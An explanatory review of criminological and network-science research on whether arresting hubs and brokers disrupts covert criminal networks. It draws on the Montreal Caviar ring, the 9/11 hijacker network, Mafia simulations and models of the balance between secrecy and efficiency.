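# Resilience of Covert Criminal Networks to Targeted Arrests of Hubs and Brokers

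## Hubs, brokers and what it means to disrupt a covert network

A covert criminal network is a group of people who commit crimes together and try to hide it, such as a cocaine importer and his couriers, a Mafia family, or a ring that steals and resells cars. Police can seldom arrest everyone at once, so they often target a hub, the member who seems to know everybody, or a broker, who links two parts of the network that would otherwise have no contact. They expect the rest of the network to fall apart. Disruption is the damage such arrests do, and resilience is the network's capacity to withstand that damage and recover from it. Researchers have used both simulated and real arrests to test whether removing hubs and brokers breaks up a network, and their findings depend a good deal on what they counted as damage and how long they observed the network.

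### How a case file becomes a network

To draw a network, a researcher needs a list of its members and a list of the pairs who have a tie. Police archives rarely hold either in a usable form. *Using social network analysis to study crime* (Bright, Brewer and Morselli, 2021) reviewed 72 published works that used lists built from official records. Twenty used investigative files, such as wiretap transcripts, surveillance reports and seized hard drives. Seventeen used court files, where a trial transcript or a judge's sentencing remarks may describe who dealt with whom, and thirteen used databases of offenders and arrests.

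The researcher then needs a rule for what counts as a tie, such as whether to include every phone call between two suspects or only calls about crime. Bright and colleagues found that "co-offending" meant a joint arrest in one study and joint participation in a crime in another. For practical reasons, the edge of the network is usually where the police or court file ends.

Police analysts were doing something similar by hand long before criminologists took it up. Sparrow (1991) described the standard method in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*. The analyst draws up an association matrix, a grid with every suspect listed along both sides and a mark wherever two of them have a known link, then puts whoever has the most marks in the middle of the chart. Sparrow objected that this ranking depends on "who you know most about", which may simply be the suspect detectives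 have followed longest. Analysts also need further evidence before they treat C as an associate of A just because both are linked to B, according to the *Social Network Analysis Primer* (2021) from the West Midlands PCC, the elected commissioner who oversees the police in that English region.

*Do all the pieces matter?* (Berlusconi, 2012) compares the networks obtained from three sets of records in Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation that ran from 2000 to 2006. Its target was a group of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, around the northern town of Lecco. When any number of calls between the same two people is counted as one tie, the 933 conversations in the wiretap records give a network of 182 members and 247 ties. The arrest warrant gives 146 members and 189 ties, and the trial judgment gives 89 members and 114 ties. The people missing from the later networks come mostly from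 the margins of the group.

### Degree, betweenness and a network of nine

A small example makes the measures easier to follow. The network has two groups of four, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, and everyone within a group is tied to everyone else in it. A ninth member, X, is tied only to A1 and B1. This gives 14 ties, six in each group plus X's two.

Density is the share of all possible ties that exist. With n members and m ties,

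density = 2m / (n(n − 1))

which here is 28/72, or about 0.39. Real covert networks are far sparser. The Oversize wiretap network has a density of 0.015.

A component is a set of members who can all reach one another through ties, directly or by way of other members. Researchers usually report the size of the largest component as a fraction S of the membership:

S = (members in the largest component) / n

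In the example, S starts at 1 because all nine members can reach each other. It also helps to count the pairs who can reach each other. A component of s members contains s(s − 1)/2 such pairs, so the nine start with 36.

The standard forms of the two measures of individual importance come from Freeman's *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978). Degree is the number of ties a member has. To compare members of networks of different sizes, Freeman divided degree by n − 1, the most ties a member of an n-person network can have. A1 and B1 have degree 4 (a relative degree of 0.5), the six ordinary members have 3, and X has 2, the lowest in the network.

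Betweenness is the number of pairs of other members whose shortest path runs through a given member. Where a pair has several equally short paths, the member gets credit for the fraction of them on which he lies:

betweenness of k = Σ g(i, j; k) / g(i, j)

The sum runs over every pair i, j that does not include k; g(i, j) is the number of shortest paths between i and j, and g(i, j; k) is the number of those that pass through k. Freeman interpreted degree as a sign of how active a person could be in a group's communication, and betweenness as a sign of how much they could control it, since someone between two others can hold back or distort information passing between them.

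For each of the nine members there are 28 pairs of other members, so the highest possible betweenness is 28. X lies between every A and every B, which is 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A1 lies between three people (A2, A3, A4) and five others (X and the four Bs), which is 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The ordinary members do not lie between any pair. An analyst who ranked suspects by their number of links would put X last, although X has the highest betweenness.

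Now arrest one person and count again.

| Arrested member | Degree | Betweenness | Largest component afterwards | Pairs who can still reach each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | – | – | 9 | 36 |
| An ordinary member | 3 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| A hub (A1 or B1) | 4 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| X | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Any arrest removes the eight pairs that include the arrested member. The ordinary member's arrest removes no others, while the hub's removes a further 15 and X's a further 16, which are exactly their betweenness scores. The figures match only because this network has no alternative routes. Where a second, longer route exists, a member can lie on many shortest paths and still be dispensable, since the others can go round him. Betweenness assumes that members always use the shortest path, which Lebert (2025), in *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime*, calls "a strong assumption".

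The example also shows that arresting people in order of rank can fail to cause the most disruption. X is the best single target, but the best pair is the two hubs. Arresting X and one hub leaves nine pairs connected, while arresting both hubs leaves six and cuts all of X's ties. Sparrow saw this in 1991 and argued that agencies should score sets of people by how many pieces the network falls into without them, a measure he admitted could "clumsily be called 'Set Strength'".

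With X in prison, the two groups have lost contact, and only 12 pairs of the remaining eight members can reach each other. If A3 then gets B2's number and calls, that single new tie reconnects all 28 pairs. The average shortest path among these eight members was 2.43 steps before the arrest and is now 1.86, because nobody has to go through X. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) summarises simulations by Duijn and colleagues in which paths also became shorter, on average, once members had found replacements for those they had lost.

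The lasting effect of an arrest therefore depends on whether the network recovers. Arresting X, the best available target, disconnected 24 of the network's 36 pairs, but one phone call between the two remaining groups reconnected all of them except the 8 that included X. The likelihood of such a call depends on whether anyone in one group knows that the other exists. X may have made sure that nobody did, because each extra tie that speeds up the work also exposes someone to detection.

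### The case for arresting hubs and brokers

Some agencies delay arrests until they can close down a whole organisation, but Sparrow described such operations as difficult, dangerous, slow and expensive, and most agencies have more leads than they can follow. The argument for targeting is that if a few members hold a network together, arresting them should be enough to break it up.

The best-known support for the idea comes from a physics paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first kind, links were placed at random, so most nodes had about the same number. The second kind was scale-free, meaning that the probability of a node having k links falls off as a power of k, so most nodes have one or two links and a few have a great many. Albert, Jeong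 and Barabási deleted nodes from each network, either at random or in order of degree, starting with the best-connected, and tracked the average shortest path between nodes and the size of the largest component.

In the scale-free network, deleting the best-connected 5% of nodes doubled the average path length, while deleting up to 5% at random left it unchanged. Under targeted deletion the network broke into small pieces once about 18% of the nodes had gone, whereas under random deletion the largest component shrank slowly and never shattered. Nearly all nodes have few links, so random deletion almost always removes a node that the paths between other nodes do not run through. The more even network broke up at about 28%, with no substantial difference between random and targeted deletion. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes showed the scale-free pattern more strongly, breaking up at about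 3% under targeted deletion.

Targeting hubs should therefore be effective in networks that have them, as criminal networks often seem to. In the Oversize wiretaps, the average member had 2.7 ties and the best-connected had 32. If the findings from physics applied directly, arresting nine well-chosen members out of 182 would double the length of the paths between members, and arresting about 33 would break the group up.

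There are good reasons to doubt that simulations of hub removal show how covert criminal networks respond to arrests. In these simulations, deleted nodes stayed deleted and the surviving ones formed no new links. That is a fair description of a computer network in the minutes after a router fails, but a poor one of a drug ring in the months after a raid. The smallest simulated networks also had 1,000 nodes, several times as many as a typical case file. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022), a retelling of the theory, notes that specialists know of several caveats to the famous result, which have received much less attention than the result itself.

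Hubs can also protect themselves. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) tests a method for hiding leaders, called ROAM ("remove one, add many"), on two real networks, a centralised New York cocaine ring and a decentralised 'Ndrangheta group. In each round, the leader drops his tie to one contact, who then forms ties to several of the leader's other contacts. After eight rounds, the cocaine ring held together much better when the simulation removed its members one by one. One or two rounds brought no gain. A leader who keeps this up becomes harder to spot, and the network depends on him less by the time police arrest him.

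Lebert traces the case for targeting brokers to Nigel Coles, who objected in 2001 that research based on life stories and court documents had focused on leaders and underrated the intermediaries who move information and goods. Berlusconi cites simulations by Xu and Chen in which covert networks were more vulnerable to losing members who act as bridges than to losing those with the most ties. Sparrow also preferred betweenness to degree, but he added that the best targets are both central and hard to replace, and the network measures don't capture how replaceable someone is. If someone else already has the same ties and can do the same job, he wrote, then "the target individual was not well chosen". In the example, A2, A3 and A4 can replace one another perfectly, but nobody can replace X until a new tie forms.

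### Fragmentation, output and duration

In studies of arrest strategies, "disrupting" a network can mean that it has broken into pieces, that its members commit less crime, or that the damage has lasted. One can easily occur without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Even how fragmented a network looks after an arrest depends on the measure. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) lists the size of the largest component and the average shortest path among the usual measures, and warns that the choice between them affects what counts as disruption. In the network of nine, the two can give opposite results. X's arrest cuts the largest component from nine members to four, which is a clear success. But if an analyst averages path lengths only over pairs who can still reach each other, the average falls from 2.43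 steps to 1, which implies that the arrest made the network more efficient. The average falls because each remaining member has a direct tie to everyone he can still reach.

A network's criminal output depends on its members' skills and supplies as well as on the ties between them. In *Brokerage Qualifications in Ringing Operations*, Morselli and Roy (2008) studied rings that resell stolen vehicles by comparing the network with the crime script, the sequence of steps from theft to sale. The comparison can show whether each fragment left by an arrest still contains everyone needed for every step. If each group of four in the example has its own thief, forger and buyer, arresting X leaves two working rings, and the number of stolen cars may not fall. If A4, an ordinary member with a betweenness of zero, is instead the only forger in either group, his arrest leaves all 28 pairs connected but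 stops the business. Sparrow made a related point about drug supply, where drugs flow one way and money the other, not always through the same people. Stopping either flow is enough to shut down the operation, even if everyone stays connected.

The arrests are meant to reduce harm, so output matters most to the public. It is also the hardest of the three to measure from a case file, because a wiretap shows who called whom but only sometimes how many kilos the network then moved.

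The figures in the table above describe the network immediately after an arrest and do not show how it changes over time. Sparrow quoted Lupsha's 1980 concern that prosecuting individual gangsters may only "open the promotion ladder" for those below them while the group and its business carry on. Testing this requires records that continue well past the arrest and date every tie, because relationships between criminals strengthen and fade from month to month. But case files tend to close once the arrests are made. Police therefore have the least information about the weeks in which A3 might find B2's number, which is one likely reason why so much of what researchers know about recovery comes from simulation.

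## A Montreal drug ring and the September 11 hijackers: secrecy against efficiency

In the network of nine, X could have introduced A3 to B2. The two groups would then have worked together faster, and X's arrest would not have separated them. But anyone in either group who talked to the police would have had more names to give. This is the efficiency-security trade-off, in which a covert network gives up some speed for safety or the reverse. It matters for targeted arrests because it affects whether a network has hubs and brokers, and how much losing them disrupts the network.

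The best-known evidence comes from Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit, who in 2007 compared a ring that smuggled hashish and cocaine into Montreal with the network around the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. Morselli (2009) reused the comparison in *Inside Criminal Networks*. Police had recorded the drug ring's phone calls for two years, but the map of the hijackers' network came largely from newspapers.

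### A map drawn from press reports

Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped working relationships in companies, mapped the hijackers' network in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002). He collected ties from major American newspapers and later from an indictment. He rated ties as strongest between men who had lived, studied or trained together, moderate between men who had travelled or attended meetings together, and weakest between men linked only by a financial transaction or an occasional meeting. From the second to the sixth week after the attacks, a new person or tie came to light almost every day. Several newspaper stories about a cell in Detroit proved false within a week, which made Krebs more careful about what he added.

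Krebs first mapped only the ties that the hijackers had formed by living and learning together. The 19 men had 27 of these ties out of a possible 171, a density of 16%. Many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart in the network. Krebs thought this was deliberate, since a captured man can expose only the people he knows, and he pointed to a video in which Osama bin Laden said that the men who trained as pilots did not know the others.

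The hijackers still had to coordinate. When Krebs added six ties from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas, the average shortest path fell from 4.75 steps to 2.79. He concluded that covert networks accept long paths for the sake of secrecy and use short-lived ties to coordinate their work. The real drop was probably smaller than the 40-plus percent he reported, because the 19 individual path lengths in his tables average 3.51 steps without the added ties and 2.61 with them, a fall of about a quarter. His software seems to have counted a pair of hijackers more than once when several equally short routes connected them.

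Krebs then added 18 accomplices who had supplied money, skills or knowledge, which gave a network of 37 people and 85 ties. Mohamed Atta, whom the press had identified as the ringleader, had the most ties, with 15. But Nawaf Alhazmi had a slightly higher betweenness, at 0.334 of the maximum against Atta's 0.318. Krebs warned that one newly discovered conspirator or tie could change who came top. Steve Connor, in *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*, quotes a 2002 paper in which Krebs ranks Atta first on every measure and takes this as support for Atta's leadership. The hijackers' main broker, judged by betweenness, therefore differs between the two versions of Krebs's work.

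Krebs considered the network very resilient. School, kinship and training in Afghanistan had given the men many overlapping ties before they reached America, and they rarely used these ties once there, so outsiders could hardly see them. He saw the pilots as a weakness because they had both a rare skill and many of the ties. Removing them would have done the most damage to the network, but nobody found them in time. US authorities had detained one man on the map, Zacarias Moussaoui, the month before the attacks. Moussaoui had two ties and a betweenness of zero, and the plot went ahead without him.

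### Why a drug ring might look different

Morselli, Giguère and Petit found that the Montreal ring had shorter paths and higher centralization than the hijackers' network, according to *Drug supply networks*, a systematic review of research on how trafficking groups are organised. Centralization measures how far a network depends on its most central member. For betweenness, the formula is

centralization = Σ (b_max − b_i) / (n − 1)

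where b_i is member i's betweenness divided by the highest possible value, and b_max is the largest of these scores. The result is 1 for a star, in which everyone has a single tie to the same person in the middle, and 0 for a network in which all members have the same betweenness.

The figures below for the hijackers come from Krebs. Those for the Montreal ring come from Anastasiadis and Antoniou (2024), who reanalysed the wiretap data in *Directed Criminal Networks* and kept track of who contacted whom.

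| Measure | Montreal ring | Hijackers and accomplices |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 110 | 37 |
| Density | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Degree centralization | 0.32 (contacts received), 0.48 (contacts made) | 0.31 |
| Betweenness centralization | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The drug ring depended much more on its main brokers than the hijacker network did. The hijacker network is five times as dense despite supposedly being more secretive, but density usually falls as a network grows, because members of a network three times the size do not have three times as many contacts.

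Morselli and colleagues attributed the difference to each network's purpose and how soon it had to act, which Morselli calls "time-to-task". A drug ring earns nothing until a shipment arrives and is sold, and then it must arrange the next one, so its members need frequent contact and short paths. The hijackers had one task and could wait for it, so they could tolerate long paths and months of silence. If this is right, police should find better targets in profit-seeking rings than in ideological ones, because constant business creates the hubs and brokers they want to arrest.

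I'm cautious about drawing conclusions from two networks, especially since the records behind them differ so much. A wiretap picks up calls, but Krebs's strongest ties were shared homes and classes, many of which a wiretap would have missed. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore come from using wiretaps for one and newspapers for the other. *Drug supply networks* also lists a study by Xu and Chen that found the opposite for path length, with longer paths in drug trafficking networks than in terrorist ones. However, their network had 3,917 people, and paths tend to lengthen with size.

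Diviák (2019), in *Criminal networks*, raises a more basic objection. The theory describes whole networks, but a network's shape comes from individual members deciding whom to trust and whom to call, and it may be one that none of them intended.

### Balancing secrecy and information

It still helps to ask what shape a network would have if someone could design it. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) treated this as a bargaining problem between secrecy and ease of communication. Its simplest scenario can be worked through with two scores.

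The information score is the number of pairs of members divided by the sum of the shortest paths between them. It equals 1 when everyone has a tie to everyone else, and falls as paths get longer. For the secrecy score, suppose that police discover one member at random and then detect each of his ties with probability p. A member with d ties exposes, on average, 1 + pd people, including himself. Secrecy is the share of the network that stays hidden, averaged over all members:

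secrecy = 1 − (1 + p × average degree) / n

The best structure is the one with the highest product of the two scores. This is the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems in which both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The scores for networks of nine members are as follows.

| Structure | Ties | Information | Secrecy, p = 0.25 | Product, p = 0.25 | Secrecy, p = 0.75 | Product, p = 0.75 |
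|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tied to everyone | 36 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Star | 8 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Two groups of four joined by X | 14 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The complete network, in which everyone talks to everyone, is best when police rarely detect ties, and the star is better when they usually do. The product is (1 − p)(n − 1)/n for the complete network and 1/2 − p/n for the star, and for any network of more than two people these are equal at exactly p = 1/2. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers showed that, in this scenario, one of these two structures is the best of all connected networks. X's arrangement scores lower than the star at both values of p because the ties within its groups reduce secrecy without shortening the long route through X.

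The star seems a strange recommendation, since arresting the person in the middle leaves no two members in contact. It does well on the secrecy score because the score counts only how many people an arrest exposes, not whether the rest can still work together. The score is also calculated as if police were as likely to find the middle person as anyone else.

When Lindelauf and colleagues let the risk of exposure depend on a member's position, the best structures changed to a ring with extra ties or a wheel, which is a ring whose members are all tied to one person in the centre. If the network has to guard against the worst case for communication, the best structures resemble a windmill, with several small groups that share a central member. In a 2008 draft of the paper, they described such solutions as "cellular-like". In *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against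 Disruption* (2009), they found that networks that balance secrecy and information withstand the capture of their best-connected members well, and they offered this to explain the survival of global terrorist networks. That prediction is about well-designed networks, so we can infer little from it about a drug ring that grew by recruiting whoever was useful.

### When cells beat hierarchies

Lindelauf and colleagues considered only connected networks, so they couldn't test whether a group might do best as separate cells. *How to Organize Crime*, by the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), allowed for separate cells. They asked why criminals cooperate when they can't take each other to court. In their model, Ann can give Bob incriminating information about herself. Bob can then punish her if she cheats, so she has more reason to cooperate. But if police catch Bob, they also catch Ann.

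In their four-person example, the organisation gains 1 for each member who confides in somebody, with no further gain if that member confides in a second person. It loses 2 for each member police catch. Police catch A and B independently with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with probability β each, where β is at least 1/4.

Suppose first that A confides in B. This does extra harm only if police catch B and would not have caught A anyway, so the expected harm is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. That is less than the gain of 1, so A should confide in B, and B in A for the same reason.

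Now C has to choose between joining A and B or pairing up with D. Because A and B know about each other, catching either one exposes both, and C with them. The chance that police catch at least one of them is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. The expected costs of C's two options are:

- confiding in A or B: 2 × (1 − β) × 7/16
- confiding in D: 2 × (1 − β) × β

C should therefore pair up with D if β is below 7/16, and join A and B if it is above. With β at 0.3, the loss is 0.42 if C pairs up with D and about 0.61 if C joins A and B. With β at 0.6, the losses are 0.48 and 0.35. The same reasoning applies to D. Two separate pairs are best when everyone runs a similar risk. When some people are much safer than others, a hierarchy is best, with the safest people in the middle holding the information about the most exposed.

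Baccara and Bar-Isaac extended this to larger groups and then asked how police should spend a fixed budget. If police watch everyone equally, the members may share no information, which is the best result for the police, or they may form pairs. When equal attention would lead to pairs, Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that police do better to leave one person unwatched and watch the rest equally. The others then do best to confide in the unwatched person, and the resulting hierarchy produces less cooperation than pairs would.

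This is nearly the reverse of targeting a hub, since police create a hub on purpose and never investigate him. I doubt that a police force could do it. The members would have to know who was under investigation and rearrange themselves, and the hub could go on committing crimes. But it shows that arresting the most people and preventing the most crime can call for different strategies.

The model also gives a reason why some hubs are hard to arrest. If police look for crimes, such as drug sales, rather than for particular people, active members run the greatest risk. The best structure can then be a hierarchy whose central member commits no crimes and so escapes detection. Baccara and Bar-Isaac compare this with the leadership of the Mafia. Terrorist groups' preparations may involve nothing illegal, so police have to watch individuals, and the model predicts small cells if police spread their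 attention evenly. In a later paper, *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008), they applied the trade-off to interrogation, reasoning that terrorists will share less information with each other if detainees are likely to reveal more.

### Price-fixers and suffragettes

Real conspiracies do not always take the shapes that work best in these models. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's 1993 study used court documents and testimony to examine how American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment secretly agreed on prices in the 1950s. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, the study compared conspiracies over switchgear, transformers and turbines. Agreeing on prices was fairly routine for the first two, while turbines required complicated decisions and a lot of information.

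The price-fixers organised themselves in the opposite way to what organisation theory would suggest for a legal business, which is a hierarchy for routine work and a decentralised structure for complicated work. The turbine conspiracy had the most complicated work and was the most centralised, while the other two had a looser, two-tier structure that put a buffer between the levels of command. Baker and Faulkner concluded that secret organisations do not follow the same logic of efficiency as legal ones. Secrecy did not lead to a single structure either. All three conspiracies had the same need for it, but the turbine group still concentrated its communication.

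The strongest predictor of a guilty verdict was having many direct contacts within a conspiracy, which supports the idea that ties expose people. The next strongest was belonging to a decentralised conspiracy. Decentralisation therefore did not protect the switchgear and transformer groups, even though it is often taken as a sign of a secure network. Top executives were at greater risk in the turbine conspiracy, perhaps because its difficult decisions needed their involvement.

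Nick Crossley, writing for the magazine of CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argues that early researchers tended to assume secrecy would produce a particular structure, while actual covert networks vary a good deal. Some are dense because they grow out of families, neighbourhoods or churches. Density can be dangerous, because a single informant has contact with a large share of the members. Other networks become sparser as the risk rises. Crossley's example is the British suffragettes, whose network thinned out as they became more militant. The trade-off is therefore a pressure on members that old friendships or a complicated job can outweigh.

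### Project Caviar: eleven seizures and no arrests

The Montreal ring shows how a network responds when police keep up that pressure for two years. Project Caviar, the investigation into the ring, ran from 1994 to 1996 and involved the Montreal Police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and forces from several other countries. Police seized every drug consignment they could identify but arrested no one until the end.

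According to *Caviar (dataset)*, the documentation of the published data, the main source for the network was 4,279 paragraphs of intercepted phone conversations, over 1,000 pages, from evidence in the trials of 22 participants. The conversations mentioned 318 people. The researchers removed 208 who had no clear part in the trafficking, such as relatives and people whom callers merely named, and kept 110. They divided the investigation into 11 phases and drew a separate network for each. The table combines the size of those networks with the seizures that Anastasiadis and Antoniou list for each two-month stage.

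| Phase | Months | Members recorded | Drugs seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 15 | – |
| 2 | 3–4 | 24 | – |
| 3 | 5–6 | 33 | – |
| 4 | 7–8 | 33 | 300 kg hashish |
| 5 | 9–10 | 32 | – |
| 6 | 11–12 | 27 | 32 kg cocaine, in three seizures |
| 7 | 13–14 | 34 | 401 kg hashish |
| 8 | 15–16 | 42 | 9 kg cocaine |
| 9 | 17–18 | 34 | 500 kg hashish, 2 kg cocaine |
| 10 | 19–20 | 42 | 2,200 kg hashish |
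| 11 | 21–22 | 41 | 27 kg cocaine, in two seizures |

The ring kept operating after losing about 3.4 tonnes of hashish and 70 kg of cocaine. The number of active members dropped to 27 in the phase with three cocaine seizures, but was back to 34 in the next phase and 42 in the one after that. The largest seizure came a year after the first, so the members could still organise a shipment of more than two tonnes after losing eight earlier consignments (three of hashish and five of cocaine).

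Morselli and Petit (2007) found that as police pressure grew, the ring decentralised and its critical members changed. Turnover was also high, with 110 people making 357 appearances across the 11 phase networks, so the average member appears in only about three phases. A police chart of the ring's key members from the sixth month could have been badly out of date a year later.

Anastasiadis and Antoniou report in *Directed Criminal Networks* that all their centralization measures reached a local peak or low point in the phase of highest activity. Betweenness centralization and the centralization of contacts received changed most sharply, by about 90%. But each phase network has at most 42 members, so one busy broker who stops using a tapped phone can change these figures greatly. *The Game is the Game* (2025), a study of an Italian cocaine network, warns more generally that measuring centrality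 at a single moment with incomplete data can mislead police about whom to monitor or arrest.

Over the whole two years, the ring also had a clear core and fringe. Anastasiadis and Antoniou found 66 members who could all reach one another in both directions through recorded contacts. The other 44 had no two-way connection with anyone, even indirectly. They might, for instance, have received instructions with no recorded way to reply. Losing one of them would have done little to the ring's communication, although the ring may still have needed their work.

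### Whether flexibility hastened the end

Morselli and Petit suggested that this kind of flexibility, which criminologists usually count as resilience, may have contributed to a more serious collapse under intensive police control. This is plausible, because a more rigid ring might have shut down after its first losses, leaving police with one or two seizures and little evidence. The Montreal ring replaced its contacts and tried again, and every new arrangement gave police more phone calls to record and more people to identify.

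The data only partly fit this account. The recorded network more than doubled, from 15 to 33 members, in the six months before the first seizure, so that growth cannot have been a response to lost consignments. The ring may have been expanding anyway, or the police may have been tapping more phones, and the same cause could explain some of the later growth and decentralisation. Early wiretaps can also make a network look centralised because, as Sparrow described, the data are biased towards well-watched suspects. Morselli asks in his 2009 book whether central participants are simply the central targets of an investigation.

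Drug networks can also decentralise without such a campaign. Bright and Delaney (2013) followed the growth of a trafficking network and found it more decentralised at the last point they measured. *Drug supply networks*, however, reports that the same study showed degree centralisation rising as the group became more interested in profit, so the trend may depend on the period and the measure.

Nobody can tell from this case whether a less flexible ring would have lasted longer, because there is no similar ring that froze after its first loss to compare it with, and police chose when to make the arrests. The evidence came from the trials of 22 people, only a fifth of the 110 members, and the files do not show whether the others found new partners afterwards.

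The case is also limited as evidence about targeting hubs and brokers, because until the final phase police seized the ring's drugs and money but left every member in place. After losing a consignment, members could go on working with the same contacts, which an arrested broker could not do. The ring's survival through 11 seizures is therefore weak evidence that it would have survived the loss of the people who organised its shipments.

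## Sicilian Mafia networks: simulated arrests when no one is replaced

Police seized the Montreal ring's drugs but left its members alone, whereas researchers studying the Sicilian Mafia have simulated arrests. They start with a network from court records, remove members one at a time or in groups, and count how many of the remaining members can still reach one another. Removed members are not replaced, so the simulations test how well a network withstands arrests but not whether it recovers.

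### Two networks from one court order

Most of this work uses the Montagna operation, an investigation by the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, into two Mafia groups in north-eastern Sicily, the Mistretta family and the Batanesi clan. Between 2003 and 2007 the two groups infiltrated public works in the province of Messina through a cartel of friendly entrepreneurs. They had fallen out over the extortion of builders on the Messina–Palermo motorway, and the most influential Mafia groups had picked a boss to settle the quarrel.

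In *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, Cavallaro, Ficara and colleagues (2020) built two networks from a pretrial detention order that a judge in Messina issued in March 2007. The phone network links two people if the order records at least one call between them, and the meetings network links them if they attended at least one meeting together. Both networks include everyone in the records, even a fruit seller or baker who only had calls with a clan member. Cavallaro and colleagues avoided a network of joint offences because such a network would depend on which acts the prosecutor chose to treat as crimes.

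| | Meetings | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| People | 101 | 100 |
| Ties | 256 | 124 |
| Average degree | 5.07 | 2.48 |
| Density | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Longest shortest path | 7 | 14 |

Clustering, the average share of a person's contacts who also have ties to each other, is six times higher in the meetings network than in the phone call network. This is largely because everyone at a meeting gets a tie to everyone else, so a meeting of ten people creates up to 45 new ties, while a phone call creates at most one. Only 47 people appear in both networks.

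### Four ways to choose a target

Cavallaro and colleagues ranked people by degree, by betweenness and by two other measures. Katz centrality gives a person credit for his contacts, their contacts and so on. It counts every route through the network, including routes that pass through the same person several times. Collective influence combines a person's degree with the degrees of people a set distance away:

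collective influence of i = (k_i − 1) × Σ (k_j − 1)

Here k is degree, and the sum runs over everyone exactly that distance from i. At a distance of one, X scores 6 in the network of nine, an ordinary member 14 and a hub 21. Collective influence ranks X, the best single target, last, as degree does.

Each simulation removed the highest-ranked person, ranked the rest again and repeated the process. The simulated police raids removed five people at a time. The outcome measured was the size of the largest component as a fraction of its original size.

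Katz centrality did worst in every combination of network, arrest method and type of tie, and collective influence came second to last. Betweenness did best, most clearly when simulated arrests removed people from the meetings network one by one. But when the simulations took account of how often people met or called, all the measures except Katz performed about equally. Counting frequency made little difference overall, because most pairs had met or called only once.

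### Checking the 70% figure

The best-known result is that removing the top 5% of people by betweenness shrinks the largest component by up to 70%. In the 2020 preprint of the same paper, Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues made the stronger claim that removing "less than 5%" cut network connectivity by 70%. The published wording is more careful because it gives 70% as the maximum and refers only to the size of the largest component, which is one measure of connectivity.

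Jia, De Meo and colleagues (2024), in *Network disruption via continuous batch removal*, cleaned the same data and found 86 people in the largest component of the meetings network and 85 in that of the phone network. A 70% fall leaves about 26 people in the largest group. Of the 60 or so no longer in it, five are under arrest and the rest are still free, in smaller groups or on their own. The Montreal ring had between 15 and 42 recorded members in each phase, so 26 people may be enough to run a criminal business.

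Jia and colleagues also merged the two networks into one with 134 people and 320 ties, which allows a rough check of the headline figure. When they removed people by betweenness, the largest component averaged 27% of the network over the first fifth of the arrests and ended that period at about 5%. If it had fallen evenly to 30% over the first seven arrests (5% of people), then evenly to 5% by the 27th, the average would have been 28%. The headline figure is therefore plausible for the merged network too, although we can't tell from an average exactly when the fall came.

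### Position against role

Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022), in *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, tried seven strategies on the two Montagna networks. Three chose targets by position: degree, betweenness and closeness, which is high for someone with short paths to everyone else. Three chose them by role:

- Soldiers carry out beatings and robberies and collect money.
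- Caporegimes each command a crew of soldiers.
- Entrepreneurs help the clans win public contracts by fraud.

The seventh strategy removed people at random, to represent police who make arrests wherever they come across a crime.

Besides the largest component and the number of components, Ficara and colleagues measured global efficiency. This is the average, over all pairs of people, of 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between them, with pairs who cannot reach each other counted as zero. In the network of nine, global efficiency falls from 0.60 to 0.43 after X's arrest, whereas average path length made the network seem more efficient.

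All three position-based strategies broke up both networks by about the 20th arrest. Targeting by betweenness worked best and random removal worst. The paper shows the gaps between strategies only as curves, so their size is hard to state. The paper is also inconsistent about roles. According to the results section, choosing people by role was as ineffective as choosing at random, except for caporegimes, who were about as good as the position-based targets. But according to the conclusion, all six targeted strategies were far more effective than random removal.

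The success with caporegimes may have little to do with their role, because the simulation removed them in order of degree and so was partly another test of targeting hubs. Ficara and colleagues also removed nodes with the same degree ranks as the real caporegimes from artificial scale-free networks. This worked just as well, which they took as confirmation that they had identified the caporegimes correctly in the model. But nodes in an artificial network have no crew or authority, so the result suggests that caporegimes make good targets because they know many people, which police could find out without knowing anyone's rank.

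The study is also a weak test of how much roles matter because it measured only how connected the network remained. If the clans could not win contracts without their entrepreneurs, arresting all the entrepreneurs might end the business and still leave most of the network connected, as with the arrest of the only forger in the network of nine.

### Phone calls and joint offences

*Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates* (Agreste, Catanese and colleagues, 2015) found that the same Mafia organisation could look fragile or almost unbreakable depending on which ties were counted. The study examined judicial documents from a ten-year period about a syndicate in northern Sicily. Its phone network had 1,716 people and 8,481 ties, and each person had about 10 ties on average. Its crime network had 104 people and 2,596 ties, nearly half of all possible ones, and each person had about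 50 on average. Two people were tied in the crime network if they had taken part in the same offence, if police had seen them together, or if they had some other link such as a joint bank transaction.

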